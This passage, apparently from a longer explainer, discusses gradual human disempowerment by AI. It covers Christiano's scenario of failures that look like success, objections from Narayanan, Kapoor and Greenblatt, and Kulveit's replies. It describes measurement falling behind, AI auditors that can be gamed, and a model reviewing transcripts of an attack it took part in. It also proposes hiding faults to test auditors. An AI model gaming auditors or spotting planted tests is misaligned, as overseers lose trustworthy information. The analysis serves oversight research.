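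In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to spread through the economy because organisations and laws take time to adapt. They expect people to remain in control and much human work to consist of supervising AI. They also argue that companies have commercial reasons to avoid AI they cannot control. One of their examples is self-driving cars. Waymo built up a good safety record and stayed in business, while Uber and Cruise gave up their programmes after serious accidents.

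Competition punishes failures like car crashes, because everyone can see a crash and knows whose car it was. But Christiano's first story is about failures that look like success. Investors who bought overrated bonds before a default, and customers who received a useless account from Wells Fargo, were slow to punish anyone. Slow adoption would give people more time to discover such failures but would not make them visible.

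AI may make them visible by measuring things that used to be too expensive to measure. A bank could interview every customer about every new account, and a ministry could have an AI system read every pupil's essays instead of relying on a short test. This objection is central because the arguments all require measurement to fall behind. It is also the hardest to judge at present. METR relied on an AI model to read most of the Hugging Face transcripts, but that model had taken part in the attack. Others can also learn to game an AI auditor, so it helps most if somebody outside the contest controls it and people regularly check a sample of its work, as in Gujarat.

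Drift may settle at a tolerable level, as it did in Braganza's simulations. But intrinsic motivation limited the drift in those simulations, and AI systems may lack it. Even if drift is stable, a level that is harmless in a sales ranking could be disastrous in managing food or weapons.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research raised another objection in a comment on "Gradual Disempowerment". He doubted that people would lose control in this way if developers could, at little extra cost, make each AI system do what its users intend. Everyone could then have an AI adviser to explain what was happening and help them defend their interests. Christiano had made a similar reply to Critch in 2021, and he considered aligning individual systems the more important problem.

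Kulveit answered such objections in "Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches" (2025). He observed that people discussing one institution tend to assume that another will solve its problems. They say, for example, that governments will share out the profits of an automated economy, without explaining why governments would still answer to citizens who contribute nothing to it. An AI system that faithfully serves the company that owns it may also work against that company's customers. These are good replies to anyone who assumes that some institution will step in, but they do not establish that companies, governments and culture will all stop serving people at the same time. If one of them continued to do so, it might be enough to restrain the others.

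### Observations that would favour each side

The two sides expect different things to happen as AI takes over more work.

| Observation | If the warnings are right | If the critics are right |
|---|---|---|
| Official scores compared with outside evidence, such as deaths or loan defaults, in highly automated industries | The scores become less accurate as automation spreads | The scores stay as accurate or improve |
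| AI auditors looking for faults that testers have hidden | They miss more faults as the audited systems improve | They find more faults |
| Time between the discovery of a harmful practice and its end | It grows, or ending the practice becomes too costly | It shrinks |
| People whose work AI has replaced | They lose public services and political influence | Governments continue to serve them |

A rise in reported incidents would not settle the dispute, because detection may have improved. Good official figures would not settle it either, because in Christiano's first story they would look good for a long time, as China's harvest reports did in 1958.

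How displaced workers are treated would be the most direct test of the argument by Kulveit and co-authors, but clear results may come too late to help much. Developers can test AI auditors now by hiding faults in a system's work and counting how many the auditor finds. They would have to make the faults hard to recognise as tests and repeat the process with each new generation of models.
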